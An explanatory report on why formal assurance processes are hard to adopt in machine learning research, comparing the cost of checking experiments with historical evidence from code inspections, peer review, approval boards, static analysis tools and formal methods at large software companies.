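# Why heavyweight assurance processes struggle to take hold in machine learning research teams

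## What assurance asks for and how machine learning research is done

Assurance means producing evidence that a system meets its safety or quality claims and having other people check that evidence. Makers of aircraft, railway signals and medical devices have done it for decades, often because the law requires it. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, developed largely without it. This became a problem once learned systems went into products, and it is a bigger one now that a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and publish policies on the dangers those models might pose. Regulators, managers and outside researchers have offered machine learning teams one formal process after another, and the teams have often ignored them, filled in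 the forms without much thought, or found something quicker. Some of this is ordinary dislike of paperwork, but a good part of it follows from how the research is done and how much work it takes to check.

### The parts of assurance

Most assurance processes combine analysis, documentation and independent review. Analysis means working out how a system could fail and testing whether it does. Documentation means recording what the team built, tested and found, clearly enough for an outsider to follow. One demanding form of documentation is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Independent review means having someone who did not do the work examine it.

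Independence comes in degrees, and companies have sometimes given it up for speed. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) recall in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, a study of teams at Microsoft, that fifteen years earlier many teams there had a separate tester working beside the developer. Those teams merged the tester's job into the developer's when they adopted DevOps, in which one team both builds and runs its software.

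A heavyweight process requires long documents, separate approvers or waiting time for every piece of work, regardless of risk. For example, a rule might require a written impact assessment and approval from a board that meets weekly for every change to a program, even a spelling correction on a help page. A lightweight process takes little effort per piece of work because it is short, scaled to risk or built into tools people already use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such process, in which the company's AI model, Claude, checks each proposed change to the company's code for defects before the change can go in. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is a large share for a check that takes engineers almost no time, but it would still have missed most of the bugs.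 The reviewer is also not independent in the usual sense, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026.

### Uptake, substance and effect

A process can "work" in three senses, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in the others. Uptake is whether people carry out the process at all. Substance is whether they do the thinking and checking it calls for, or only fill in the form. Effect is whether errors or harms fall as a result. A team that replaces a heavy process with a light one has kept its rigor if the new process is as effective at reducing errors or harms, even if it involves much less paperwork.

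Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for machine learning models in live use. Their findings on code review show that a process's uptake, its perceived usefulness and its effect can differ widely. Changes to production code generally went through review, but several engineers said they reviewed code to conform to good software practice and did not find it very useful; one called it "really not worth the effort". Yet one of these doubters, a manager in autonomous vehicles, remembered a large change in which a reviewer reading the code noticed that the training labels were reversed. In production the mistake would have slightly reduced accuracy, and the manager could think of no other way anyone would have found it. Although this is a single anecdote, it is a reason not to judge a process's effect by its users' opinion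 of it.

Monitoring, the practice of tracking a live model's data and performance, had a different problem. An engineer in finance kept some of these measurements partly to have an explanation ready if someone asked why performance had dropped, but doubted that the measurements could prevent a drop. Monitoring had been adopted there, and even had some substance, but the engineer saw little effect from it.

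### How a machine learning team works

A conventional software project can, in principle, start from a specification and check the finished program against it, but a machine learning team more often starts with a score and a list of guesses about how to improve it. Amershi and colleagues, who interviewed 14 Microsoft engineers and received 551 survey replies, divide the work into nine stages: deciding what the model should do, collecting data, cleaning it, labelling it, choosing which features to use, training the model, evaluating it, deploying it and monitoring it. A bad result during evaluation or monitoring can send the team back to any earlier stage, including the first, so the requirements can change too. Other software teams also work in loops, but Amershi and colleagues found the amount of experimentation needed to arrive at a good model peculiar to machine learning.

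In a typical experiment, someone changes the data, a setting or the design of the model, trains the model once, measures it on data held back from training, and keeps or drops the change. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed wanted to get from a new idea to a trained model in about a day, and expected few ideas to reach production. The interviewers argue that a high failure rate is fine as long as bad ideas are dropped early.

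It is hard to establish afterwards what produced a given result. At Microsoft the data and its format could change many times a day. Training also involves chance, because a model usually starts from random values and sees its examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, so the same code with a different seed gives a somewhat different model. Three of the 18 engineers said forgotten seeds caused bugs. Seven complained that some knowledge about experiments and systems existed only in colleagues' memories, and one said the team learned faster than it could write things down.

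Incentives also encourage this way of working. Academic careers depend on publications, and company teams get credit for improving a model's scores or the product's earnings. Researchers get neither publications nor credit for carefully recording a failed run. The autonomous-vehicles manager described their most productive colleague as the one who experimented fastest, and thought it fairly common for people to try everything and then find a nice-sounding reason for whatever worked.

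Unsurprisingly, experimental code generally went unreviewed at these companies, and even the most mature of them had no coding guidelines for machine learning experiments. One engineer, who had once blamed laziness, came to see standard software practices as "contradictory to the agility of analysis and exploration". These people had live products to protect, so a research team further from any user presumably has even less reason to stop and document its work.

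### What coding agents have changed

In 2022, human attention limited how many experiments a team could run. Shankar and colleagues heard from engineers who had tried running many ideas in parallel but went back to one at a time because they could not keep track. AI coding agents, which write and run code on their own for minutes or hours, have eased that limit. Anthropic reports that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses computing power, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

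Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, gave a small public example in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, an agent edits a training script, runs it for a fixed time of about five minutes, keeps the edit if the model's error on held-back data falls, and otherwise undoes it. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements cut a larger model's training time by about 11%.

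Checking has not kept up with researchers' use of AI coding tools. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts collected in the summer of 2025. In each, a researcher described one task they had done with an AI tool and how they judged the result. The researchers came from many sciences. Just over half said they had run the code, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. They may have checked more than they mentioned, but their confidence in their evaluation had no reliable connection with the methods they reported.

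As runs get longer, the difficulty shifts from checking code to finding out what the agent did. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents almost daily, on runs of under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One confirmed that the agent had followed the plan and only later found a coding error that had affected the result. Another discovered by accident that the agent had capped a sample at 20 when the design called for 2,000. A third lost an entire experiment to one wrong if-statement and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to suspect the result.

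### What it costs to check everything

Suppose, for illustration, that a team runs N = 200 experiments and a share p = 5% survive, which leaves ten. Full assurance takes c = 2 working days per experiment. The team could do this work for every experiment, or wait until the promotion point, when an experiment becomes something others will rely on, such as a product, a paper or a released model. Medical-device law separates research from design at roughly this point. If the team waits, it must reconstruct records it did not keep, which takes r = 3 extra days for each survivor.

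Assuring everything: N × c = 200 × 2 = 400 days

Assuring survivors at the promotion point: N × p × (c + r) = 10 × 5 = 50 days

The first policy costs eight times as much as the second, and 380 of its 400 days go on work the team throws away. To see how painful reconstruction would have to be before the first policy won, set the two totals equal. N cancels, leaving c = p(c + r), and so:

r = c(1 − p)/p = 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 days

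Reconstruction would have to take 38 days per survivor, almost 13 times the assumed figure. On these numbers, a researcher who objects to filling out a form for every run has a sound argument.

The answer depends heavily on p. In Karpathy's run, 20 of 700 experiments survived, just under 3%, so the break-even at the same c is 68 days. A manager in online advertising told Shankar and colleagues that 40 to 50% of their team's ideas reached an initial launch and that the team then dropped about half of those. If the promotion point is the final cut, p is 20 to 25% and the break-even falls to between 6 and 8 days. If it is the initial launch, the break-even is 2 to 3 days, and with r = 3 the team gains nothing by waiting. The case for waiting therefore applies to early, speculative work, and it weakens as a team's ideas improve or as the team filters them before counting them.

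The interviews suggest that r is usually small when reconstruction is possible at all. Most participants in the study by Suh and colleagues spent between half an hour and a few hours making sense of a run. One of the 2022 engineers recalled losing a day and a half to a result that turned out to come from the wrong inputs. But if nobody kept the seed or the version of the data, the result may be impossible to recover. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems built to do research, finds that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds and execution traces that would let an outsider re-derive a reported number. AI can do some of the reconstructing. Anthropic notes that AI systems' success rate on CORE-Bench, a test that supplies a paper's code and data and asks for its results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But in *Can Coding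 Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), where some tasks started from the paper alone, the best agent succeeded about half the time.

### Two things that change the answer

Automatic record-keeping lowers c, the time assurance takes per run. If reconstructing a run (r) still takes 3 days and 5% of runs survive (p), assuring every run takes less time than assuring only the survivors afterwards once c drops below pr/(1 − p), about 0.16 of a day, or an hour and a quarter. Software is unlikely to reduce c that far, because c includes thinking and review as well as records. But a team can log every run and do the rest of the assurance only for the survivors. If logging takes five minutes of attention per run, logging 200 runs takes about two days. The ten survivors then need 2 days of assurance each and no reconstruction, so the total is 22 days instead of 50.

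Tools of this kind have existed for years, and engineers like them. By 2019, teams at Microsoft were tagging each model with the data and version behind it, and engineers told Shankar and colleagues that experiment-tracking tools made them faster. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) points to tools that help engineers fix the gaps left when they skip logging in a hurry.

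The cost formula also leaves out the value of keeping logs of discarded runs. If 200 experiments each test a change that does nothing, about ten will pass a one-in-twenty test of statistical significance by luck, which is the number that survived in the example. A reviewer who sees only those ten cannot tell luck from progress. Selecting the best results also favors errors that inflate them, since runs with errors that lower results are more likely to be discarded. The surviving runs therefore need closer scrutiny than an average run, and the reviewer needs to know how many others were discarded.

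But a complete record can still be hard to understand. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends publishing an agent's instruction files and the full transcript of the conversation with it, but acknowledges that this takes significant effort. Suh and colleagues gave 14 researchers complete transcripts of long agent runs, both in a standard chat workspace and in a tool that showed the agent's decisions as a branching tree. Participants reported understanding the decisions better and with much less effort when they used the tree, though the study did not count the errors they found. Both interfaces held the same record, so its presentation affected how well participants felt they understood the decisions. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, builds checks into the agent's workflow because experiments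 otherwise easily turn into confirmations of the first hypothesis. It still relies on a human expert for the final verification.

Harm during the experiment itself also changes the answer. Waiting saves 350 days over 200 runs, or 1.75 days per run, so assurance beforehand is the better choice if it would prevent more than 1.75 days' worth of harm per run on average. A single run that does more than 350 days' worth of damage is enough, provided early review would have stopped it.

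Some experiments clearly carry this kind of risk. Companies often test a new model on a small share of live traffic, perhaps 1%, which exposes those users to its mistakes before anyone has decided to adopt it. Some companies first run the model in "shadow mode", where users don't see its predictions, which removes most of that exposure. Damage can also be confined to the company. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The team doesn't always bear the harm itself. It benefits from the 350 days it saves, but a bad live test may harm users, which is one reason for outsiders to insist on checks that a team wouldn't choose itself.

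The 200 runs don't all need the same rule. A team can ask at the start whether a run could affect users or shared systems, or involve anything dangerous, and review it early only if it could. This depends on someone being able to tell in advance, which is easy for a change to an advertising model and much harder for a frontier model when the experiment is meant to find out what the model can do.

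## Code review: from formal inspections and approval boards to peer review

Programmers argued about how thoroughly to check each piece of work long before machine learning teams did. In code review, someone other than the author reads a program and looks for problems. In the 1970s IBM promoted a heavyweight version with fixed roles, forms and a meeting. Most companies now use a short exchange of comments in a web tool. Researchers ran experiments on several of the steps that companies dropped, so there is some evidence of how useful those steps were.

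### Inspections at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) sets out a procedure in which a small team reads a program's detailed design before anyone codes it, then reads the code once it first compiles cleanly. The work can't pass either checkpoint until its author has fixed every error the team found.

Four people make a good team: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who runs the inspection. The moderator has some brief training and preferably comes from an unrelated project, which gives the team a degree of independence. An inspection has five steps:

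1. Overview. The team is introduced to the design as a group. Code inspections skip this step.
2. Preparation. Each member studies the material alone, at roughly 100 lines of design or 125 lines of code an hour. They also look at which kinds of error recent inspections found most often, and at checklists of clues to them. One item asks whether a branch tests the correct condition, such as "X = ON" when it should be "X = OFF".
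3. Meeting. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the team moves on without discussing solutions. Sessions last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.
4. Rework. The author fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up. The moderator confirms that the author has resolved every one. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

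The moderator also keeps an error log. One entry in Fagan's sample log records that a program used the wrong variable while counting the spaces before a name. Error totals by type and module show which parts of a program need another look, and programmers learn which mistakes they tend to make. Fagan insisted that managers never use the log to appraise programmers.

For systems programming, such as work on an operating system, each inspection took 90 to 100 person-hours in total. Fagan warned that teams under deadline pressure would neglect inspections unless managers scheduled them like any other work. Some programmers at first thought their projects were too small or too unusual to need inspecting, but Fagan found that a few inspections usually changed their minds.

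Fagan measured success by the share of a program's errors that inspection found. Nobody knows how many errors a program contains, so the total used is the number found by inspection, testing and early use. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program of 4,439 statements found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found 8 more per thousand, and six months of use found none, so inspection had caught 82% of the known errors. In one systems project at IBM, the figure was about two thirds. Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are looser meetings led by the author of the work. In later testing, inspected code had 38% fewer errors than code that had been through a walk-through.

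These figures are impressive, but they come from the method's inventor, who cautioned that they might not be typical. The Aetna result is based on one program written by two programmers. The comparisons also could not show which part of the process was responsible. It may have been the checklists, the meeting, or simply having several people read the code carefully.

### Testing the parts

Inspection meetings were an obvious target because several busy people had to find an hour when they were all free. According to Communications of the ACM, a 1997 literature survey by Bruce Hungerford found that these meetings slowed projects by an average of two weeks.

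In 1993, Lawrence Votta questioned whether inspection meetings were worthwhile. In his study of design inspections at AT&T, only about 5% of the faults first came to light at the meeting, according to *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues. But a later study of code inspections at the same company put the share at around 30%.

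To explain the gap, McCarthy and colleagues went back to their field notes on the code inspections. Developers found many new faults in meetings that certain people attended, whoever else was there. Some developers used preparation only to get to know the code and waited until the meeting to look for faults. Where the notes were detailed enough to tell, only 30% of the new faults came from a visible group discussion. Much of the meeting's value may have come from making people look at the code a second time.

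*What Makes Inspections Work?*, by Porter and Votta, describes an experiment on this idea with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers. Some teams prepared alone and then searched for faults at a meeting. Others searched alone and then met to pool their findings and look for more. A third group searched alone twice and never met. This group found the most faults, because a second solitary search turned up more new faults than a meeting did. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reached a similar result with 31 teams. On average, the members' pooled individual findings contained more real defects than the list the team agreed on after meeting. The meetings did help weed out false alarms.

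Larger inspection teams also took up more staff time. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested the effect of team size on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for telephone-switching software. The developers carried out 88 inspections over 18 months, each covering about 300 lines of code on average. For each inspection, the researchers randomly assigned the reviewers, the team size (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two). Pairs found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four, while single reviewers found fewer. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs made no difference to the defect rate. When the author had to fix the first pair's findings before the second pair could start, the wait before the meeting doubled from about 10 working days to 20, and the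 researchers soon dropped that arrangement.

The experiment included 26 single-session inspections by pairs and only 13 by teams of four, so it could have missed a modest advantage for larger teams. It is also odd that larger teams showed no advantage, since reviewers of the same code rarely found the same defects. Porter and colleagues noticed that teams of four rejected more of their members' findings at the meeting, and wondered whether some of the rejected findings were real defects.

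Lucent's reviewers had no checklists or assigned technical roles, so this experiment did not test Fagan's systematic search. Porter and Votta tested it in another experiment, where 48 graduate students and 21 professionals looked for defects in requirements documents. Some searched however they liked, some used a checklist, and others followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect, with each member of a team taking a different class. Reviewers using scenarios found more defects than those using either alternative, and were no worse at noticing defects outside their assigned class. Reviewers using checklists did no better than those with no method.

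These experiments suggest that companies could safely have dropped the meeting and about half the reviewers, and should have put more effort into how each person searches for defects. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, still maintained that inspections improved quality and cut delivery time and cost. Meanwhile, Lucent tried a web tool that eliminated the meeting and let reviewers see one another's comments as they worked. In early results, inspections finished about 25% sooner, with no apparent drop in defects found.

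### Peer review at Google

Tool-based review later became the norm. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied it at Google using the records of 9 million changes made between 2014 and 2016, 12 interviews and a survey. An author prepares a change, looks over the results of automated tests and bug-finding tools, and sends the change to a reviewer. The reviewer compares the old and new versions, comments on particular lines and, once satisfied, approves the change. It can't enter the codebase without that approval.

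Half of all changes modified 24 lines or fewer, and over 10% modified a single line. Most had one reviewer. The median time from start to approval was under four hours, compared with 15 to 20 hours in earlier studies of projects at Microsoft and AMD. Each week, developers reviewed a median of four changes and spent a median of 2.6 hours doing so, or around 40 minutes per change.

Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find bugs, according to the early employee who brought it in. The employee told the researchers that review marked the company's move from a research codebase, built for quick prototypes, to a production one. In this report's terms, Google added assurance at a promotion point. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code. Developers still describe it as a way to teach one another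 and keep the code consistent, and newcomers get more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues.

The process was widely adopted because the tools enforced it, and people liked it. All 44 survey respondents agreed that review at Google was valuable. But when asked about one recent change, only two said the comments had found a bug.

Google's developers made about 20,000 changes each working day, so if reviewers across the company found bugs at the same rate of two in 44 changes, they would find roughly 900 a day. Per line, however, the rate looks low. One bug in every 22 changes of 24 lines is about two per thousand lines, while the median inspection at Lucent found 12 per thousand. The comparison is crude because it rests on two survey answers and a median change size, and because Google's automated tests had probably removed many bugs before review. Still, the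 difference is consistent with the work each process requires of a reader.

Fagan's team had the specification in the room and worked through every branch of a module, whereas a reviewer at Google mostly reads the lines that changed. About half the errors that inspections found at Aetna were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. A reviewer comparing old and new code can easily see what the author wrote but is much less likely to notice what the author forgot. Modern review also dropped the classified error log, and with it the routine estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Sadowski and colleagues did not measure how many bugs reached users, so their study does not establish whether Google kept its rigor.

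### Approval boards

Many companies added change approval boards, groups from outside the team, often managers and specialists, that must approve changes before they go live. Regulations sometimes encourage this by requiring segregation of duties, which means no one may approve their own change.

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that runs an annual survey on how companies deliver software. Its 2019 State of DevOps report, *Accelerate*, drew on almost 1,000 responses. Respondents whose organizations required approval from an outside body or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. It recommended review by a teammate, backed by automated tests. Review by a teammate also satisfies segregation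 of duties.

DORA's explanation is that approval takes time, so finished changes pile up and teams release them together. Large releases are riskier, and when one fails, managers add more approvals. The survey data supported the link between more approvals, larger and less frequent releases, and more failures.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a team makes 25 changes a week and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure.

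Releasing each change separately: 2% of releases fail

Releasing all 25 together: 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40% of releases fail

The weekly release fails 20 times as often. It takes longer to repair, because any of 25 changes could be the cause. But both policies let through the same number of bad changes, one every two weeks on average. Now suppose a board reviews the weekly release and catches half the bad changes.

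Releasing together after the board's review: 1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22% of releases fail

This board has halved the number of bad changes that reach users, but its company's failure rate is still 11 times that of the team with no board, so a survey of failures per release would make the board look harmful.

DORA's survey could easily have this problem. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents estimated what percentage of "changes to production or released to users" had degraded the service and needed fixing. Someone whose company releases weekly might well count each release as one change. Respondents also chose from broad bands, the lowest being 0 to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 14% to 7% would have left the answer unchanged.

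The 2.6 figure has a different weakness. DORA sorted respondents into performance groups partly by how often they released software and how long a change took to go live. Waiting for a board's approval directly lengthens that time, so some of the association follows from how the groups were defined. The figure is good evidence that boards are associated with slow delivery, but few of their defenders would dispute that.

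Failed releases could also be the cause of approval boards. DORA itself observes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so troubled companies would have more boards even if boards did no harm. Respondents answered at a single point in time, so the data can't show whether the board or the trouble came first. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and its contacts, and acknowledges that the sample probably leans towards organizations already familiar with DevOps. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) likewise associates effective change management with more automation and less manual approval, but both companies sell automation tools. A much better test would follow companies before and after they abolish a board, and count harmful changes instead of failed releases.

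Still, a company that wants an approval board should have some evidence that it catches problems, and DORA looked for that evidence and didn't find it. DORA gives a plausible reason why boards would miss many problems. People far from the work may not understand what a change will do, and sending every change through the same process leaves too little attention for the risky ones. DORA recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny and having the board coordinate teams and settle major business decisions. This keeps some outside review without requiring it for minor changes such as spelling corrections.

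### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Peer review takes little time when people write code slowly enough for colleagues to read it. At Google's old pace, a developer spent 2.6 hours a week on four reviews. If coding agents multiplied the number of changes by ten, reviewing them with the same care would take 26 hours a week. If developers kept to 2.6 hours, each change would get about four minutes. Fagan inspections would be even less practical, because at Fagan's reading rates four people would need about 59 person-hours to prepare for and inspect 1,000 lines of code, which an agent can write in minutes.

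Having Claude review each change, as Anthropic does, removes most of that burden. Claude would have caught about a third of past bugs, but this figure isn't comparable with Fagan's 82%, because those bugs had already slipped past whatever checks were in place and were presumably harder to find than average. Catching a third of them is a useful gain from an extra layer of review, but it is weaker support for removing the existing layers.

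Companies can easily count how many of an AI reviewer's comments lead to a change in the code, but the Lucent experiment shows that this number could mislead. Authors there acted on 78% of the issues recorded in inspection meetings. That 78% was made up of 18% that were real defects and 60% that concerned readability and coding style. An AI reviewer could therefore have most of its comments accepted and still miss the bugs that matter. Fagan's measure is more informative. It divides the number of bugs the reviewer found by the total of those bugs and any that turned up later.

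AI might also make it practical to bring back some of the inspection practices that modern review dropped. A model can do the tedious work of paraphrasing every branch, and a team could run many copies, each following a scenario for one class of defect, and log the defects they find by type. Scenarios worked for people partly because different readers looked for different things. Copies of one model may miss the same defects, particularly if that model also wrote the code, so a team would need to test whether the extra copies find anything new.

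Google introduced code review to make sure that another person understood the code, and even a very good AI reviewer wouldn't do that. If an agent writes a change and a model approves it, nobody may understand it. People can still read the risky changes in full, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample also lets them check the AI reviewer, but it has to be fairly large to be informative. If people carefully read 50 approved changes and find nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all approved changes could still contain a defect they would have noticed.

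## Automated bug-finding and proof at Google, Facebook and Amazon

Peer review takes a person's time for every change, so large software companies also use programs to look for bugs. Most of these programs do static analysis, examining code without running it. A simple static check might look for "if" statements that lack the braces marking where they end. A more ambitious one follows a value through several files to see whether it could be missing when the program needs it. Formal proof is more ambitious still, and until recently it could take experts years. Google, Facebook and Amazon each got ordinary engineers to use some version of these methods, usually by accepting weaker guarantees than the method could provide.

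### Why developers ignored the warnings

In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at a large company and four of them graduate students with industry experience. They also watched most of the developers use a tool while thinking aloud. All 20 thought static analysis was worth using, but 19 had trouble understanding the results, and most had complaints about the output or how the tool fitted into their work. One developer could not find out why a tool objected to a line of code or what to write instead. Another described sifting through so many warnings that the usual reaction was "ehhh forget this".

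*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in Java programs. In 2006 Google began running it every night and posting the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because it wasn't part of their normal work. Google then tried filing bug reports, and in May 2009 it set aside a week for hundreds of engineers to review 3,954 warnings. They filed reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Some of this neglect was reasonable, because many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

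### Infer at Facebook

Facebook had the same problem with a much more sophisticated tool. Infer, which grew out of academic research on proving programs correct, writes a short summary of what each procedure in a program needs and what it might return. It reuses that summary wherever another procedure calls that one, so it can trace a problem across many files without analysing them all again. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found code that used a date without checking that it existed. The missing value came from five calls down, and Infer's explanation ran to 61 steps. A reviewer reading only the changed lines would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

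Facebook first ran Infer once a night on all the code for its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, yet the developers acted on almost none of them. Facebook then had Infer post its warnings as comments during code review, and only for problems that the change under review had introduced. Developers fixed over 70% of these. When Facebook made Infer's code public in 2015, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

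This surprised the Infer team more than it surprised the developers. A warning from the nightly list interrupted developers' work and made them recall code they might not have touched for months. Someone else might even have written it, perhaps someone who had since left. A warning during review reaches the author while they have the change in mind and expect to revise it, but only if the analysis is quick. Infer takes about 15 minutes on average, and a comment that arrived after an hour could miss the discussion.

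Timing probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because the two arrangements reported different bugs. The nightly list covered code that had already been tested and used, so its worst bugs had mostly been fixed. Google noticed this effect when it surveyed developers about its own checks, and they considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were first building their code to be real, compared with 21% of those flagged in code already in the codebase. Some of Facebook's improvement may have come from showing developers bugs that mattered more. Reporting bugs earlier is better on either explanation, but moving old warnings to a new place won't necessarily make them popular with developers.

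Showing warnings in code review isn't enough, either. Google's third attempt with FindBugs did that too, but Google dropped it in 2011, partly because too many unhelpful comments had made developers distrust the tool. By 2019 Facebook's developers had fixed more than 100,000 problems that Infer reported. That is excellent uptake, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the fixes prevented for users.

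### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

Google's next system, Tricorder, runs many separate checks on each code change and shows the results during review. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the change's author to deal with a warning, and either of them can click "Not useful". If a check's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team turns it off until the check's developer improves it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, roughly 5% as many. Checks that can stop a program from building must produce no unhelpful warnings at all.

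Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer saw it and did nothing, even if the bug was real. One check warned about a formatting function that accepted only one kind of placeholder. About once a week someone reported the warning as wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain the restriction. A correct warning that nobody could explain clearly might have been switched off.

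The bigger worry is that the 10% limit ignores how serious a bug is. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to look into a warning, and each real bug would cause 40 hours' worth of harm. If a share p of the warnings are real, the check is worth running when

p × 40 > 0.25, or p > 0.6%.

If only one in 50 of a check's warnings were right, developers would spend 12.5 hours reading warnings to save 40 hours, yet Google's 10% limit would remove the check. This calculation leaves out lost trust. If a noisy check teaches developers to skim past every automated comment, they will also miss bugs that better checks would have caught. Experience with FindBugs suggests that this happens, but nobody has measured the effect well enough to say that 10% is the right limit.

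Even Infer would have failed by Google's definition, because its fix rate of 70% means developers did nothing about 30% of its warnings. Facebook's check for data races, bugs in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it, had a fix rate of only about 50%. Developers valued it anyway, because such bugs are very hard to track down by hand. Google's checks in 2018 also mostly avoided reasoning across several procedures. At Facebook, over half the fixes for missing values, data races and security flaws in 2017 involved bugs that required such reasoning to find. I would expect a company to miss these bugs if it kept only simple checks that nearly everyone agreed with.

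Facebook avoided some of this loss by sending uncertain warnings to security staff instead of the engineer who wrote the change. Zoncolan, its tool for finding security flaws, comments on a change only when its warnings of that type are very reliable. It sends less certain warnings to a security engineer on duty, and the rest go on a list that security specialists work through later. Over six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe problems in changes under review and another 122 through the specialists' list. Facebook would have missed all 122 if it had shown warnings only to the engineers who wrote the changes, though some were in old code that no check on new changes could have caught. Zoncolan found 43% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers paid for reporting flaws.

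### Checking designs and storage at Amazon

Everyday static analysis tools look for known types of mistake, so a clean result doesn't mean the program is correct. Formal methods prove mathematically that a design or program has a stated property for every input within the proof's terms, not just the inputs someone tested. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, adopted two forms of formal methods, neither of which proves that finished code is correct.

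Since 2011, engineers at Amazon have checked system designs by describing them in TLA+, a language for writing down the states a system can be in and the steps between them. They also write an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, such as "the system never loses data it has confirmed as saved". A program called a model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system, perhaps one with three servers, can reach. If any state breaks the invariant, the checker lists the steps that led to it.

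*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes a flaw that model checking found in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases. A particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose customers' data, and the shortest version of it took 35 steps. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the flaw. Testing struggles here because there are so many possible sequences. If only two things could happen at each step, there would be 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, and a random test would almost never hit the one that mattered. A model checker can handle this because many sequences lead to the same state, which it has to examine only once.

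Amazon engineers learned TLA+ well enough in two to three weeks to get useful results. Its supporters there avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" when introducing it, because colleagues assumed such methods were impractical. They called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead. Newcombe and colleagues were advocates of TLA+ and had no comparison group, but TLA+ found a data-loss bug that every other check had missed, which is persuasive by itself.

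Model checking a design can miss bugs that appear only with more servers than the small version includes, and it doesn't guarantee that the code follows the design. The second limitation causes real trouble. Researchers have proved that Raft, a widely used method for keeping several servers' records identical, is correct. Yet Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) reports that the company, which sells testing software, found bugs in every major implementation it tested. Programmers had changed the method to make it faster or added features that the proof didn't cover. Antithesis then had Claude write TLA+ models based on the code of two implementations, compared the models with records of the code running, and fixed both until they agreed and the proofs succeeded.

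Amazon's second method checks the code itself. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes its use on ShardStore, over 40,000 lines of code that store data on disks for Amazon's S3 service. For each main component, Amazon's engineers wrote a much simpler program that should behave the same way. For example, ShardStore's index is a complicated structure on disk, and the simpler version is an ordinary lookup table in memory. A tool generates random sequences of operations, runs them on both versions and reports any difference. Further checks simulate crashes and try different orderings of operations that run at the same time.

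This stopped 16 problems from reaching customers, including subtle ones involving crashes and simultaneous operations. Because the simple versions are ordinary code kept alongside the real code, engineers without training in formal methods could update them whenever ShardStore changed. But the team gave up certainty. Random sequences can miss the one that triggers a bug, and if both versions contain the same misunderstanding, their results will match and both be wrong.

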